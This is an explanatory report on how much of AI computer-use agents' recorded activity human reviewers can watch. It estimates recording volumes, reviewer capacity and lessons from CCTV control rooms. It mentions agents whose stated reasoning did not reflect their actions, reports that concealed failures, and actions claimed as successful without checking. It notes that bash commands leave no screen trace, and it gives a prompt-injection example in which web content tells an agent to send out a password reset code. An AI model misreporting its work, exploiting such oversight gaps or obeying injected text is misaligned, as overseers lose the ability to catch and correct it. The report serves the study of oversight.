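# How much of AI agents' recorded activity people can watch, and when watching counts as oversight

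## What is recorded when a computer-use agent works, and who reviews it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software as a person would, by looking at a screen and using a mouse and keyboard. Developers use these agents to fill out forms, test websites and carry out tasks in other programs. A session is one continuous run of one agent on one task. Because the agent works through a screen, the company running it can record the session for a person to watch later. A session recording is a video of the screen or an ordered set of screenshots, often with a log of the agent's actions.

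People cannot watch everything that is recorded when a company runs many agents at once, day and night, because each reviewer can concentrate for only so many hours a week. How much of the recorded activity people can watch, and how much they must watch for it to count as oversight, both depend on what the recordings contain, since a reviewer cannot notice an event that left no trace in them.

### The working cycle

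A computer-use agent consists of an AI model and an ordinary program that connects the model to a computer. The program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which returns an action, such as a left click at given coordinates or a line of text to type. The program carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot. This cycle repeats until the model stops returning actions or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Anthropic calls this cycle the "agent loop" in *Computer use tool*, its documentation for developers who build on its Claude models.

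In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. Claude clicks to open a web browser and asks for a screenshot. Later it clicks near the top of the screen, types "pictures of cats" and asks for another screenshot. Claude can send the click, the typing and the screenshot request together in what Anthropic calls a batch action. The program runs the batch in order and stops at the first failure. Only the screenshot returns an image, while the click and the typing return a short text such as "OK", so several actions can take place between screenshots.

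OpenAI goes further in its developer guide, recommending that its GPT-6 Astra model write a script instead of requesting clicks and keystrokes from a fixed list. One script can combine many actions, repeat them or choose between them based on a condition, and the program returns a new screenshot after a short group of actions. Batches and scripts reduce the number of rounds the model needs. They also leave fewer screenshots for a person to review later if the recording consists of those the model received.

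### What a session recording holds

A continuous video is the most complete record of the screen. Companies already record people's work on virtual desktops this way, and Citrix's *AI-powered insights for session recording* describes software that analyses the videos.

Other products, such as Microsoft's agent-building product Copilot Studio, keep one screenshot per step. Copilot Studio's session replay is a series of screenshots with buttons for moving through them. A log beside it lists each action's type, screen coordinates and time. A summary gives the instructions, the length of the run, the number of actions and the number of times the agent turned to a person. The record also lists the websites and applications the agent opened and the credentials it used.

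For agents that work only inside a web browser, the recording can consist of page data. Cloudflare (2026), which runs browsers for automated programs, records the state of the web page so that a person can replay the session after it ends. *Session Recording and Replay*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes recordings of page changes, clicks, scrolls, form entries, error messages and network requests. The reviewer gets a video player with a timeline and can jump from a listed action to the moment it happened.

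### What a recording leaves out

The screen shows only part of the agent's work. In Anthropic's example, Claude has a mouse and keyboard, a text editor, and bash, a program that runs typed commands. Anthropic notes that Claude typically uses the text editor and bash alongside the screen. A bash command can copy or delete a file without opening a window, so a video of the desktop would show nothing while it ran. The command would appear only in a log of the model's requests, if the company running the agent keeps one. Anthropic advises developers to log all actions and review the logs.

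Many recordings also lack the model's reasoning, which is the text a model writes as it works out what to do. The Claude models that support Anthropic's current tool omit this text by default, though a developer can ask for a summary. Microsoft's transcripts include reasoning messages next to the screenshots. These messages help a reviewer understand why an agent pressed a particular button, but they are weak evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which an agent's stated reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

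Some gaps come from the recording software. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Browser*, session replay relies on a browser extension that works only in the browser context AWS provides at the start, so replay does not work in any new window or context that the automation code creates. Sessions of only a few seconds may leave no recording. An older product had different gaps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an agent since withdrawn, explains that the agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which protected passwords. OpenAI's compliance logs for businesses covered the conversation with the user but left out the agent's actions and reasoning.

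Whether a recording exists and how long it lasts depend on how the tool is set up. AWS and Cloudflare record a session only if the developer turns recording on. With Anthropic's tool, screenshots and actions stay in the developer's environment, so the developer has to arrange to store them. Microsoft stores detailed logs by default but deletes them after seven days unless the customer chooses a longer period. Customers can also leave screenshots out of the detailed logs, although the basic transcript still includes them.

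### Watching live and reviewing later

A person can watch a session live and stop an action, or review the recording afterwards, when the agent has already sent the email or deleted the file. The later reviewer may still be able to repair the damage or change the agent's instructions before the next run.

Users can watch Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop computers, as it works. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a browser that opens in a side panel, where the user can see Claude click, type and fill in forms. Anthropic advises users to stay close to tasks with real consequences and to stop a task if something looks wrong. It also recommends this browser to people who want to hand off the web part of a task and keep working, and those people will often be looking at something else.

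Microsoft's session replay lets a person review a run afterwards by opening it from the agent's list of activity and stepping through the screenshots. AWS sells live viewing and later review in one product. While a session runs, an authorised person can open a live video stream and take control of the browser. After the session ends, the recording is available in the same console. Skyvern, which makes software for automating browser tasks, also provides both. Its "Take Control" button pauses the agent. The live stream closes when the task ends, but the recording, screenshots and action history remain.

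A batch action can complete several steps within one turn of the cycle, before even a person watching closely has time to react. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want human confirmation of consequential actions to put the check before each action in the batch. OpenAI gives similar advice about purchases, data transmission, destructive changes and other steps that are hard to reverse.

An agent can also pause and request help, so a person doesn't have to watch all the time. In a preview feature of Copilot Studio, the agent emails a designated reviewer when it needs confirmation or more information. The run stays paused until the reviewer answers, and it stops if no answer comes before a deadline. But the model's own behaviour triggers the request, and Microsoft warns that the agent may not send one when a person would have wanted a pause. It says customers should not treat the requests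 as a fail-safe.

Mitchell and her co-authors argue that oversight has to happen during the run, because reviewing only an agent's output misses errors and some consequences are irreversible. They also observe that agents generate actions and text faster than users can meaningfully review them. But watching live requires a person to be present for the whole session, and they don't explain how to find enough people to do it. A company with many agents is therefore likely to depend heavily on recordings.

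### Who reviews, and what they look for

The first reviewer is usually the user who gave the agent its task. The user knows what the agent was supposed to do but also has their own work to finish, and Mitchell and colleagues regard this double role as one of the main difficulties of overseeing agents. In a company, other departments may take over the reviewing. Microsoft markets session replay to "operations, security, and compliance teams" that want to inspect an agent's behaviour step by step. Anthropic lets organisations send a stream of events from Claude Cowork to their security staff's monitoring software. The AI developer's staff can also be reviewers. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI allowed a limited number of authorised employees and contractors to see users' content, including screenshots, for purposes such as investigating abuse or a security incident.

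These people look for different things, and four kinds of event recur in the documentation.

- **Errors.** The agent may click the wrong button or enter the wrong figure. Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes acts as if an action had succeeded without checking the result, so a reviewer cannot take the agent's final message as proof that it did the task.
- **Actions beyond the task.** Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, a guide from the American college, tells users to stop Claude if it opens files or sites they did not mention, or if the task seems to be growing beyond what they asked.
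- **Leaked data.** Citrix lists what its software searches for in recordings: personal details, financial and health records, source code, network addresses and the keys that give programs access to online services. A company can set how many seconds the data must stay on the screen before the software flags it. With agents, typing can be a leak too. OpenAI counts entering sensitive information into a form as transmitting it.
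- **Manipulation by web content.** A web page or document can contain hidden instructions that redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner. The agent comes across a malicious comment that tells it to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to another website.

Manipulation is particularly hard to see in a recording, because the instructions that manipulate the agent may be invisible on the page, and the harmful action may come many steps after the agent read them. In an earlier version of its documentation on review requests, Microsoft warned that the screenshot in a request might contain nothing malicious, since the agent's safety checks may respond to several pieces of context together. It told reviewers to go through the activity history as well. A reviewer who samples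 single screenshots would probably miss such a case.

A reportable event is any event that a reviewer is meant to notice and report, whether or not it is one of these four kinds.

### The quantities, and a first example

Five quantities are enough to calculate how much of this activity people see. The example, fleet A, has one reviewer and 10 agents that each run 40 hours a week. The inputs are illustrative assumptions.

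| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Fleet A |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Recorded hours | Hours of session recording that the fleet produces in a week | 400 |
| W | Reviewing hours | Hours a week that one reviewer spends on recordings, including pausing, rewinding and taking notes | 25 |
| r | Review ratio | Reviewing hours needed for one recorded hour | 1.25 |
| f | Coverage | Share of the recorded hours that a person watches | 5% |
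| p | Detection probability | Chance that a reviewer who watches a session notices a given reportable event in it | 0.6 |

Ten agents working 40 hours each in a week produce 400 hours of recordings. The reviewer has 25 hours that week and needs 1.25 hours to review each recorded hour, so they can review 20 recorded hours, or 5 percent of the total. If each session lasts one hour, the reviewer sees 20 of the 400 sessions.

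A reviewer does not notice everything in those 20 sessions. Effective coverage is the chance that the reviewer watches the session containing a given reportable event and notices the event. It equals coverage multiplied by the detection probability, which for fleet A is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3 percent. Out of 100 reportable events, the reviewer would on average watch the sessions containing five and notice three. This assumes that the reviewer picks sessions without any hint about which ones contain an event.

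Gaps in recordings affect the result in two ways. First, G excludes unrecorded hours, so a company that records only half of its agents' work could report twice the coverage without watching anything more. Second, the detection probability of 0.6 applies only to events that the recording shows. If an agent deletes a file through a background command that leaves no trace on the screen or in the log, the probability of detecting the deletion is zero, however many reviewers the company hires.

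## How many hours of recording parallel agents produce

The amount of recording depends on how many agents run at once and how long each one runs. If N agents run at once and each runs for h hours a week, the fleet produces G recorded hours a week:

G = N × h

The formula assumes the company records every session. Each agent has its own screen and recording, so 10 agents working through the same hour produce 10 hours of recording.

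### Three fleets

Fleet A is the small fleet from the earlier example. Fleet B has 200 agents and fleet C has 30,000. Each agent in fleets B and C runs nonstop, or 168 hours a week. All of these values are assumptions.

| Fleet | Agents running at once (N) | Hours each runs per week (h) | Recorded hours per week (G) | Time needed to play one week's recordings back to back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 400 | 17 days |
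| B | 200 | 168 | 33,600 | 3.8 years |
| C | 30,000 | 168 | 5,040,000 | 575 years |

N is the number of agents running, which may be fewer than the company has set up. If that number changes during the week, using its average gives the right total. A company that runs 300 agents for 12 hours each day and 100 for the other 12 averages 200 agents and produces the same 33,600 hours as fleet B.

A company that has only session data can calculate its total hours by multiplying the number of sessions by their average length. If sessions last an hour, fleet C runs about 5 million sessions a week. Many real tasks are shorter. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed current models on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, and on OSWorld2, a harder set with longer tasks. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra averaged 89.5 seconds per task on OSWorld and about 15 minutes on OSWorld2.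 Fleet A's 400 hours could therefore hold about 16,000 of the shorter sessions or 1,600 of the longer ones, and G would be 400 in both cases.

Recorded hours are also a poor measure of how much work a fleet does. In the same tests, Kimi K3 at its highest reasoning setting and GPT-6 Astra at its high setting both scored 89.6 percent on OSWorld, but Kimi took 443.7 seconds per task and Astra took 100.8. For 10,000 such tasks, a company would record about 1,230 hours with Kimi and 280 hours with Astra.

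### Where the time goes

*Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of research on agents that work through screens, defines end-to-end latency as the time from the start of a task to its success or failure. The agent does nothing on the screen for much of that time because it is waiting for the model, the software it operates or a person.

Waiting for the model usually takes the longest. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed each stage of two agents' work on 39 OSWorld tasks. GTA1 spent 75 percent of its time planning, 23 percent having a model choose between candidate plans, and 0.7 percent carrying out actions. Agent S2 spent 53 percent planning, 34 percent checking whether its last action had worked, and 1.6 percent carrying out actions. At those rates, an hour of recording would contain about 25 seconds of action by GTA1 or 58 seconds by Agent S2.

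Those agents were very slow. One took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which the researchers estimate would take a person under 30 seconds. Models have become much faster since then, but agents still spend time waiting for them. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra needed 89.5 seconds for an average OSWorld task, of which 75.7 seconds (85 percent) went to calls to the model and the agent's own processing. Executing actions and returning screenshots took the other 13.8 seconds.

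Most of those 13.8 seconds were spent waiting. Two widely used test systems pause for two seconds after every action so that a menu can open or a page can load before the next screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues kept a similar delay in their main tests. They also built a faster version without it, which cut the computer's processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. But the whole task, and therefore its recording, took longer, 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5, because screenshots sometimes arrived before the application had responded. In one case the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and 5.8 seconds later asked for another.

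Neither set of tests included time spent waiting for people, which can be longer than all the other time combined. If an agent asks for a password at 12:10 and the user replies at 12:40, the recording includes half an hour in which nothing happens, unless the software stops recording while the agent waits.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how often such pauses occur in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35 percent of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 12 percent to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11 percent to get approval. New users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent.

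Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. If we assume the agent waited five minutes before each intervention, its waiting time would have fallen from 27 minutes per session to about 17. Experienced users' recordings are therefore likely to include less time when the agent is waiting for a person.

### How much remains without the waiting

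If a share w of the recorded time is waiting, removing the waiting leaves G × (1 − w) hours. At 70 percent waiting, fleet A's 400 hours shrink to 120. The table also shows the result for 85 percent, the share of its time that Astra spent on model calls and its own processing.

| Fleet | Recorded hours per week | Left if 70% is waiting | Left if 85% is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 120 | 60 |
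| B | 33,600 | 10,080 | 5,040 |
| C | 5,040,000 | 1,512,000 | 756,000 |

The saving is large for every fleet, but fleet C would still leave at least three-quarters of a million hours a week.

The result depends on what the software treats as waiting. Cutting every stretch between two logged actions would also remove anything that changed on the screen, such as a message that arrived while the model was planning. The software could keep the message by cutting only the stretches in which the picture stays the same, but it would then keep moving advertisements too, and so would shorten recordings of busy web pages less.

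Cutting the waiting from a recording leaves all of the agent's clicks and entries in a shorter video, so a reviewer may have to pause more often to follow them. A company that trims its recordings therefore can't assume that a reviewer will get through them at the old speed.

Some of what remains is repetition. Abhyankar and colleagues looked at tasks that GTA1 failed after more than 50 steps and found that 66 percent of the steps were in loops, where the agent kept trying nearly the same thing because it had picked the wrong place on the screen. One loop, in a task to make Bing the default search engine, lasted 27 minutes. A reviewer could recognise a loop like that quickly, but software that only removes still pictures might leave most of it in.

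### Steps and screenshots per hour

A series of screenshots leaves out the waiting time, so the number of images is a better measure of the reviewer's work than the number of hours. Dividing 3,600 seconds by the average time per step gives the steps per hour. The table is calculated from the average times and counts in the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, and it assumes one screenshot per step. A step in those tests can be a batch of several actions.

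| Model and reasoning setting | Task set | Seconds per task | Screenshots per hour | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | OSWorld | 86 | 588 | 997 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | OSWorld | 127 | 470 | 567 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | OSWorld | 90 | 236 | 768 |
| Kimi K3, max | OSWorld | 444 | 95 | 435 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | OSWorld2 | 1,386 | 381 | 821 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | OSWorld2 | 1,387 | 330 | 521 |
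| GPT-6 Astra, low | OSWorld2 | 904 | 170 | 603 |
| Kimi K3, max | OSWorld2 | 4,825 | 50 | 288 |

An hour of recording can therefore contain between 50 and almost 600 screenshots. At Astra's OSWorld rate of 236 an hour, fleet A would produce about 94,000 screenshots a week, fleet B 7.9 million and fleet C 1.2 billion.

The number of screenshots in a recording can understate how much an agent did. Astra and Claude Opus 5 took about the same time per OSWorld task, but Astra combined more actions into each step, so its recording would have fewer than half as many images. Astra averaged 19 actions per task in about 6 steps, so roughly 13 actions had no screenshot of their own. Combining actions also shortens the session. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra, at its highest setting, to one action per response, its score stayed the same but the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127.

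The rate can also fall during a session. In the 2025 tests, later steps took longer because each new request to the model included the history of the earlier steps. Agent S2 took more than 40 minutes on a 50-step task, or fewer than 75 steps an hour. If other agents slow down in the same way, a company that measures only the first few minutes of its sessions will overestimate the number of screenshots in a long session.

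### How many agents companies run

Fleet C's size is based on the number of agents Anthropic runs. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post about how much of the work of building AI is now done by AI. According to Mint's news report on the post, *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Soni reported the same number for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

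If 30,000 is the average number of agents running at once over the whole week, they run for 5,040,000 hours a week, the same as fleet C. If 30,000 is the number running during a typical working hour and fewer run at night, the total is lower.

Most of these agents write programs and run commands, which leaves text logs, and nobody records a screen. The amount of video given for Fleet C is therefore hypothetical. It is how much a company would have if it ran computer-use agents on the same scale and recorded them all.

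The August figures also give a rough idea of how busy such agents are. Mint reported that Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions that month. Over 31 days, 30,000 agents run for 22.3 million hours, so 1 billion decisions would be about 45 per agent per hour, or one every 80 seconds. Astra took a step every 15 seconds on OSWorld. The gap would make sense if agents that write code spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish, but the two rates are hard to compare because a decision may not be the same as a step and the billion is a minimum.

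Agents that work through a screen probably make up a small part of current use. When Anthropic analysed nearly 1 million actions by agents its customers had built on its models, almost half were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The sample over-represents work that takes many small actions, such as programming, so software engineering's share of all agents may be smaller.

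Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later study by Anthropic, compared with the 40 hours assumed for each agent in fleet A. A company with 1,000 such users would still produce 20,000 hours of recording a week if each user ran one agent throughout that time and the company recorded it all.

### How long agents run

In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and had barely changed over several months. Among the longest runs, the length that only one in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell slightly, which Anthropic attributes partly to an influx of new users. These times exclude the pauses before the user's next instruction, so a recording of the whole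 session would be longer.

Some published figures for how long agents can work are much larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a result from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR's hours measure how long a task would take a skilled person. The model may need much more or much less time, as Anthropic explains in the earlier study of Claude Code. The double-spacing task took an agent at least 24 times as long as the estimate for a person, but GPT-6 Astra averaged 89.5 seconds on 50 OSWorld tasks, while the median for people on the original 369 was 112 seconds. A company therefore has to time its own agents to estimate how much recording they will produce.

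### When tasks and fleets both grow

Because G is the number of agents multiplied by the hours each one runs, it grows faster than either when both increase. Suppose the company with fleet A doubles its agents from 10 to 20 and gives them longer tasks, so that each runs 80 hours a week instead of 40. It then records 20 × 80 = 1,600 hours a week, four times as many as before. If it instead triples both original numbers, it records 3,600 hours, nine times as many.

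The agents in fleet B already run nonstop, so if they get longer tasks, they complete fewer of them, and G stays at 33,600 as long as the company keeps only 200 running. But G rises if the company keeps starting tasks at the same rate. Fleet B starts 200 one-hour sessions every hour. If the sessions grow to two hours and the company still starts 200 every hour, 400 agents will be running at once and G will double to 67,200. If the company also doubles the number of sessions it starts, 800 agents will be running at once and G will reach 134,400.

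Faster models shorten the recording of each task. If every task in fleet B took half as long, the company could do the same work with 100 agents and 16,800 recorded hours a week. If it kept all 200 agents running instead, it could complete twice as many tasks but would still record 33,600 hours a week, with about twice as much work in each hour.

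## How many recorded hours one reviewer can get through

A reviewer paid for 40 hours a week can't spend all of them on recordings. The table shows one way to arrive at the 25 reviewing hours assumed for fleet A, next to a stricter and a more generous set of assumptions. All figures are weekly averages over a year.

| | Strict | Standard | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hours | 40 | 40 | 40 |
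| Leave and sickness | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| Training and meetings | −4 | −3 | −3 |
| Breaks | −6 | −5.5 | −5 |
| Rotation to other work | −4 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Reviewing hours (W) | 20 | 25 | 30 |

In the standard case, leave and sickness take 10 percent of paid time, or a little over five weeks a year. After training and meetings, 33 hours remain. The reviewer rests for five minutes after every 25 minutes of work, so breaks take a sixth of those hours. Another 2.5 hours go to other work, such as following up on events the reviewer has reported, to provide a change from watching. The strict case has a break after every 20 minutes and the generous case after every 30.

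These averages include the weeks when the reviewer is away, so reviewers spend more hours on recordings in a week at work than the table shows. The standard reviewer spends nearly 28 hours in such a week, or about 5.6 hours a day. The daily figure is 4.7 hours in the strict case and 6.3 in the generous case.

### What control-room guidance says about breaks

Most published advice on how long people can watch screens concerns CCTV control rooms, where operators watch live pictures from security or traffic cameras. *Human factors in CCTV control rooms*, a guide from CPNI, the UK's official security advice body, covers shift patterns, training and tasks that require prolonged watching. CPNI notes that organisations running control rooms often concentrate on the equipment rather than these factors.

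*Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012), a literature review for a Dutch research project, cites a report by Wood and Clarke that operators stay more attentive if they work in 20-minute blocks with five-minute rests. The review also cites sources that limit general surveillance to three hours without interruption and six hours a day. Some tasks call for much shorter periods. Operators checking railway level crossings were more likely to maintain good detection if an inspection lasted less than five minutes.

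Pikaar (2015), in *Human Factors Guidelines for the design of CCTV-systems*, applies the three-hour limit only to low-intensity monitoring. For intensive or continuous monitoring, he recommends blocks of no more than 20 to 30 minutes with five-minute breaks. Operators should spend the breaks away from the monitors, without email or games. Phone calls and paperwork also count as rest, so the standard reviewer could gain up to 2.5 reviewing hours a week by replacing some breaks with their other off-screen work.

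Reviewing an agent's session is probably closer to intensive monitoring, since the reviewer has to read what is on the screen and compare it with the task. At a review ratio of 1.25, a one-hour session takes 75 minutes to review, or three blocks of 25 minutes. The reviewer takes two breaks and has to recall where the task stood after each one.

The six-hour limit leaves little room to raise W. The generous case already exceeds it, and the standard case is only about 25 minutes a day below it. Pikaar also advises employers to aim for a workload of 80 percent of working time, leaving the other 20 percent for personal needs, social contact and rest. In the standard case, reviewing and other work fill 83 percent of the time that remains after leave, training and meetings (27.5 of 33 hours). Asking each person for more than 25 hours of reviewing would go against at least some of this advice.

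The evidence behind these limits is thin. Schreibers and colleagues found useful field experiments only in the work of Wood and his colleagues, and judged that too little to generalise from. Pikaar rates the evidence for his limits on monitoring time as moderate. The literature also deals mainly with live cameras, which an operator can't pause.

*Optimising CCTV footage review* (Hillstrom, Hope and Nee, 2008) examines how people review recorded footage, which is closer to what a reviewer of agents does. It recommends regular short breaks to stay alert and avoid muscle strain, and a room where the reviewer can work alone without interruptions. A user who reviews their own agent's sessions between other tasks is unlikely to have those conditions.

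### From reviewing hours to recorded hours

Dividing the reviewing hours W by the review ratio r gives fleet A's reviewer 25 ÷ 1.25 = 20 recorded hours a week.

Of the 75 minutes spent on each recorded hour, 60 could go to playback at normal speed, 10 to pausing and rewinding, 3 to writing notes, and 2 to second opinions. Second opinions would average two minutes if a colleague spent 20 minutes on one session in ten. The colleague's time counts because it comes out of the same pool of reviewing hours.

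Playing the recording at double speed would cut playback to 30 minutes. If the other work still took 15 minutes, r would fall to 0.75. This figure doesn't account for anything the reviewer might miss at that speed.

A ratio of 2 is also plausible. The reviewer might need an hour of pausing, checking and writing for every hour of playback if the agent works in an unfamiliar program or the company wants a detailed report. The next table combines three values of r with the three values of W.

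| Review ratio (r) | 20 reviewing hours | 25 reviewing hours | 30 reviewing hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 26.7 recorded hours | 33.3 | 40 |
| 1.25 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |

One reviewer can get through 10 recorded hours a week under the strictest combination of assumptions and 40 under the most generous, compared with the standard 20. Over these ranges, the review ratio affects the result more than the schedule does. Raising weekly reviewing time from 20 hours to 30 multiplies the result by 1.5, while lowering the ratio from 2 to 0.75 multiplies it by about 2.7.

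If a second person reviewed every session in full, each recorded hour would take 2.5 hours of reviewers' time, and the company would get through only 10 recorded hours per reviewer.

Cutting the waiting time out of recordings lowers r if the company still counts the original hours. Suppose 70 percent of an hour is waiting, leaving 18 minutes of video. With the same 15 minutes for pauses, notes and second opinions, the hour takes 33 minutes to review, and 25 reviewing hours cover about 45 recorded hours. But if the denser video doubles those 15 minutes, the hour takes 48 minutes to review, and the same 25 hours cover only about 31. That is still more than the 20 covered without cutting, but much less than the 67 a manager would expect from dividing 20 by 0.3.

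For a recording made of screenshots, r depends on how many there are. An hour of GPT-6 Astra's OSWorld tasks produced 236 screenshots, and an hour of Claude Opus 5's produced 588. At 10 seconds per screenshot, a reviewer would need 39 minutes for Astra's hour and 98 minutes for Claude's. The same 25 reviewing hours would cover 38 recorded hours of Astra's work or 15 of Claude's. Astra's screenshots also leave out more of its actions, so its review would be faster partly because the reviewer would see less of what it did.

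A company can measure r, the number of hours it takes to review one recorded hour, by timing its own reviewers. If they spend 18 hours on 12 one-hour sessions, r is 1.5, and a person who reviews for 25 hours a week will cover about 17 recorded hours.

### Keeping one seat filled

A company that wants someone watching live at all times must cover 168 hours a week. Each person watches for only 25 hours of a 40-hour paid week, so the company needs 168 ÷ 25 = 6.7 people, compared with 4.2 if they watched for all 40. It needs 8.4 people in the strict case and 5.6 in the generous case.

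Handovers add 5.25 hours a week to the seat, assuming three shifts a day with 15 minutes' overlap at each change. That raises the standard figure to 6.9 people, so the company would hire seven. A real schedule may need more people to cover nights and unexpected absences.

Fleet B's five reviewers have a combined 125 reviewing hours a week, which isn't enough to watch even one agent around the clock. To have one person watching each of its 200 agents at all times, the company would need 1,344 reviewers, before allowing for handovers.

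### How many cameras operators watch

Control rooms avoid needing that many staff by giving each operator many cameras. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) cites a survey of 11 British control rooms that had between 27 and 520 cameras per operator.

The recommended numbers are much lower. Schreibers and colleagues found that most of the literature put the maximum at 16 pictures, and that Wood and Clarke recommended no more than nine when the pictures contain a lot of movement. For an operator who must scan images and detect targets reliably, Wood and Clarke advised one active monitor, with the others blank until an alarm or event turns them on. The chance of detecting an incident falls substantially above about 100 cameras per operator.

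For *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), Keval and Sasse observed and interviewed 38 operators and 13 managers in 13 control rooms. They found too many cameras and too few operators, along with poor-quality recordings, badly configured equipment and systems that did not work together. Earlier researchers had identified the same failures, but the control rooms' design had not improved in a decade. *See no evil*, by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, reports that the operators Keval and Sasse studied felt overwhelmed by the amount of information they had to handle.

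In another study in the Dutch review, three operators, or two at night, were responsible for 1,100 camera views. They looked at each view briefly and switched often. When they spotted an incident, they contacted the police and then immediately turned to other cameras instead of waiting for the police to arrive, so that the other views wouldn't go unwatched for too long.

*Detection of Crime, Resource Deployment, and Predictors of Success* describes a randomised trial in Newark, New Jersey, in which the city added an extra camera operator and two patrol cars. The operator monitored selected cameras during 40 four-hour shifts, and the patrol cars responded only to what the operators found on those cameras. Because the city added the operator and the cars together, the trial can't show how much either would have achieved alone.

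Pikaar notes that many control rooms exceed the recommended 12 to 16 images and still have satisfied users. He therefore proposes counting "scenes", sets of related images that an operator watches for one purpose. In one of his examples, an operator handles four trouble spots in a town centre by checking 30 images of each within five minutes. That is 120 images in total, or 2.5 seconds per image. An operator might spot a fight or a crowd in that time, but could hardly read an email that an agent is about to send.

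Ten agents entering invoices into the same program would probably be easier to follow than ten agents doing unrelated tasks, because the reviewer would know what each screen should look like. But each invoice has its own figures to check, so watching the ten sessions would still be more work than watching one scene.

### Several screens at once

Watching several screens can increase the total number of events a person detects, even if they miss more on each screen. Stainer and colleagues report that participants in Tickner and Poulton's test, which used pictures from prison cameras, detected 83 percent of suspicious events with four monitors, 84 percent with nine and 64 percent with 16. If events are equally common on every screen, multiplying the number of monitors by the detection rate gives the equivalent number of perfectly watched screens.

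| Monitors | Events detected | Equivalent in perfectly watched screens | Events missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 3.3 | 17 |
| 9 | 84% | 7.6 | 16 |
| 16 | 64% | 10.2 | 36 |

Going from four monitors to nine added 4.2 screens' worth of detection without reducing accuracy. Going from nine to 16 added only 2.7 and more than doubled the share of events missed. Of these three arrangements, a company that wants one operator to catch as many events as possible would choose 16 monitors, while one that needs a high chance of catching each event would choose nine.

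A reviewer of agent sessions might gain in the same way. Suppose they play four one-hour recordings side by side and pause all four whenever one needs attention. Playback takes one hour in total, and each recording still needs 15 minutes of other work, so the four recorded hours take two hours to review. The ratio of reviewing hours to recorded hours falls to 0.5, and 25 reviewing hours cover 50 recorded hours instead of 20.

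Whether playing four recordings at once helps depends on how much detection falls. A reviewer who watches one recording at a time gets through 20 hours and notices 60 percent of the reportable events, which is equivalent to watching 12 hours perfectly. Playing four at once raises the total to 50 hours, so the reviewer catches more events that way only if they still notice more than 24 percent of them.

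The fall is likely to be larger than in the prison study. A suspicious event on a prison camera can be visible as movement, but an agent entering the wrong bank account number looks the same as one entering the right number. To spot the error, the reviewer has to know the task and read the number, and while doing so they aren't reading the other three screens.

The amount on each screen matters, as does the number of screens. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2017), in *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays*, asked people to find an object that kept disappearing and reappearing in photographs of city centres. In the first experiment, 15 students took longer to find it among four or nine photographs than in one. In a second experiment, the researchers traced the difference to the total amount of visual information, whether in one scene or several. A single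 spreadsheet or full inbox could therefore be as demanding as several views of a quiet car park.

They also found that people who knew which photograph would change did as well as they did with a single photograph, and that people spotted an important object among nine photographs faster than a minor one among four. A reviewer might therefore manage several sessions at once if the events they're looking for are conspicuous, such as an agent opening a banking site during a task unrelated to money. Small errors in text would be much harder to spot. But these experiments used still photographs, and a reviewer also has to follow what an agent is doing over time.

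Switching between screens adds work. Hodgetts and colleagues explain that an operator who moves to another camera has to work out what is happening there before they can judge it or anticipate what comes next. A person reviewing an agent also has to recall the user's instructions and the steps the agent has already taken. A reviewer who returns to a session after two minutes may find a completed form and not know where its figures came from.

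A trial described by Schreibers and colleagues also gives some direct evidence in favour of viewing one picture at a time. Ten traffic operators looked for objects on the hard shoulder of a road. They detected them more reliably with single images than with four on a screen, although checking the images one after another was somewhat slower.

Experienced operators may prefer to watch one camera at a time. In a 2013 study, Stainer and colleagues tracked the eyes of two police CCTV operators in Dundee. The operators had a wall of 47 monitors, and each also had a smaller screen that showed a single camera. In every session, both spent more than 90 percent of their time on the single-camera screen, and one didn't look at the wall at all in two of the three sessions. The sample is very small, with 15 minutes of recording per session, and it shows what the operators preferred, not how much they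 detected.

### When agents need only occasional attention

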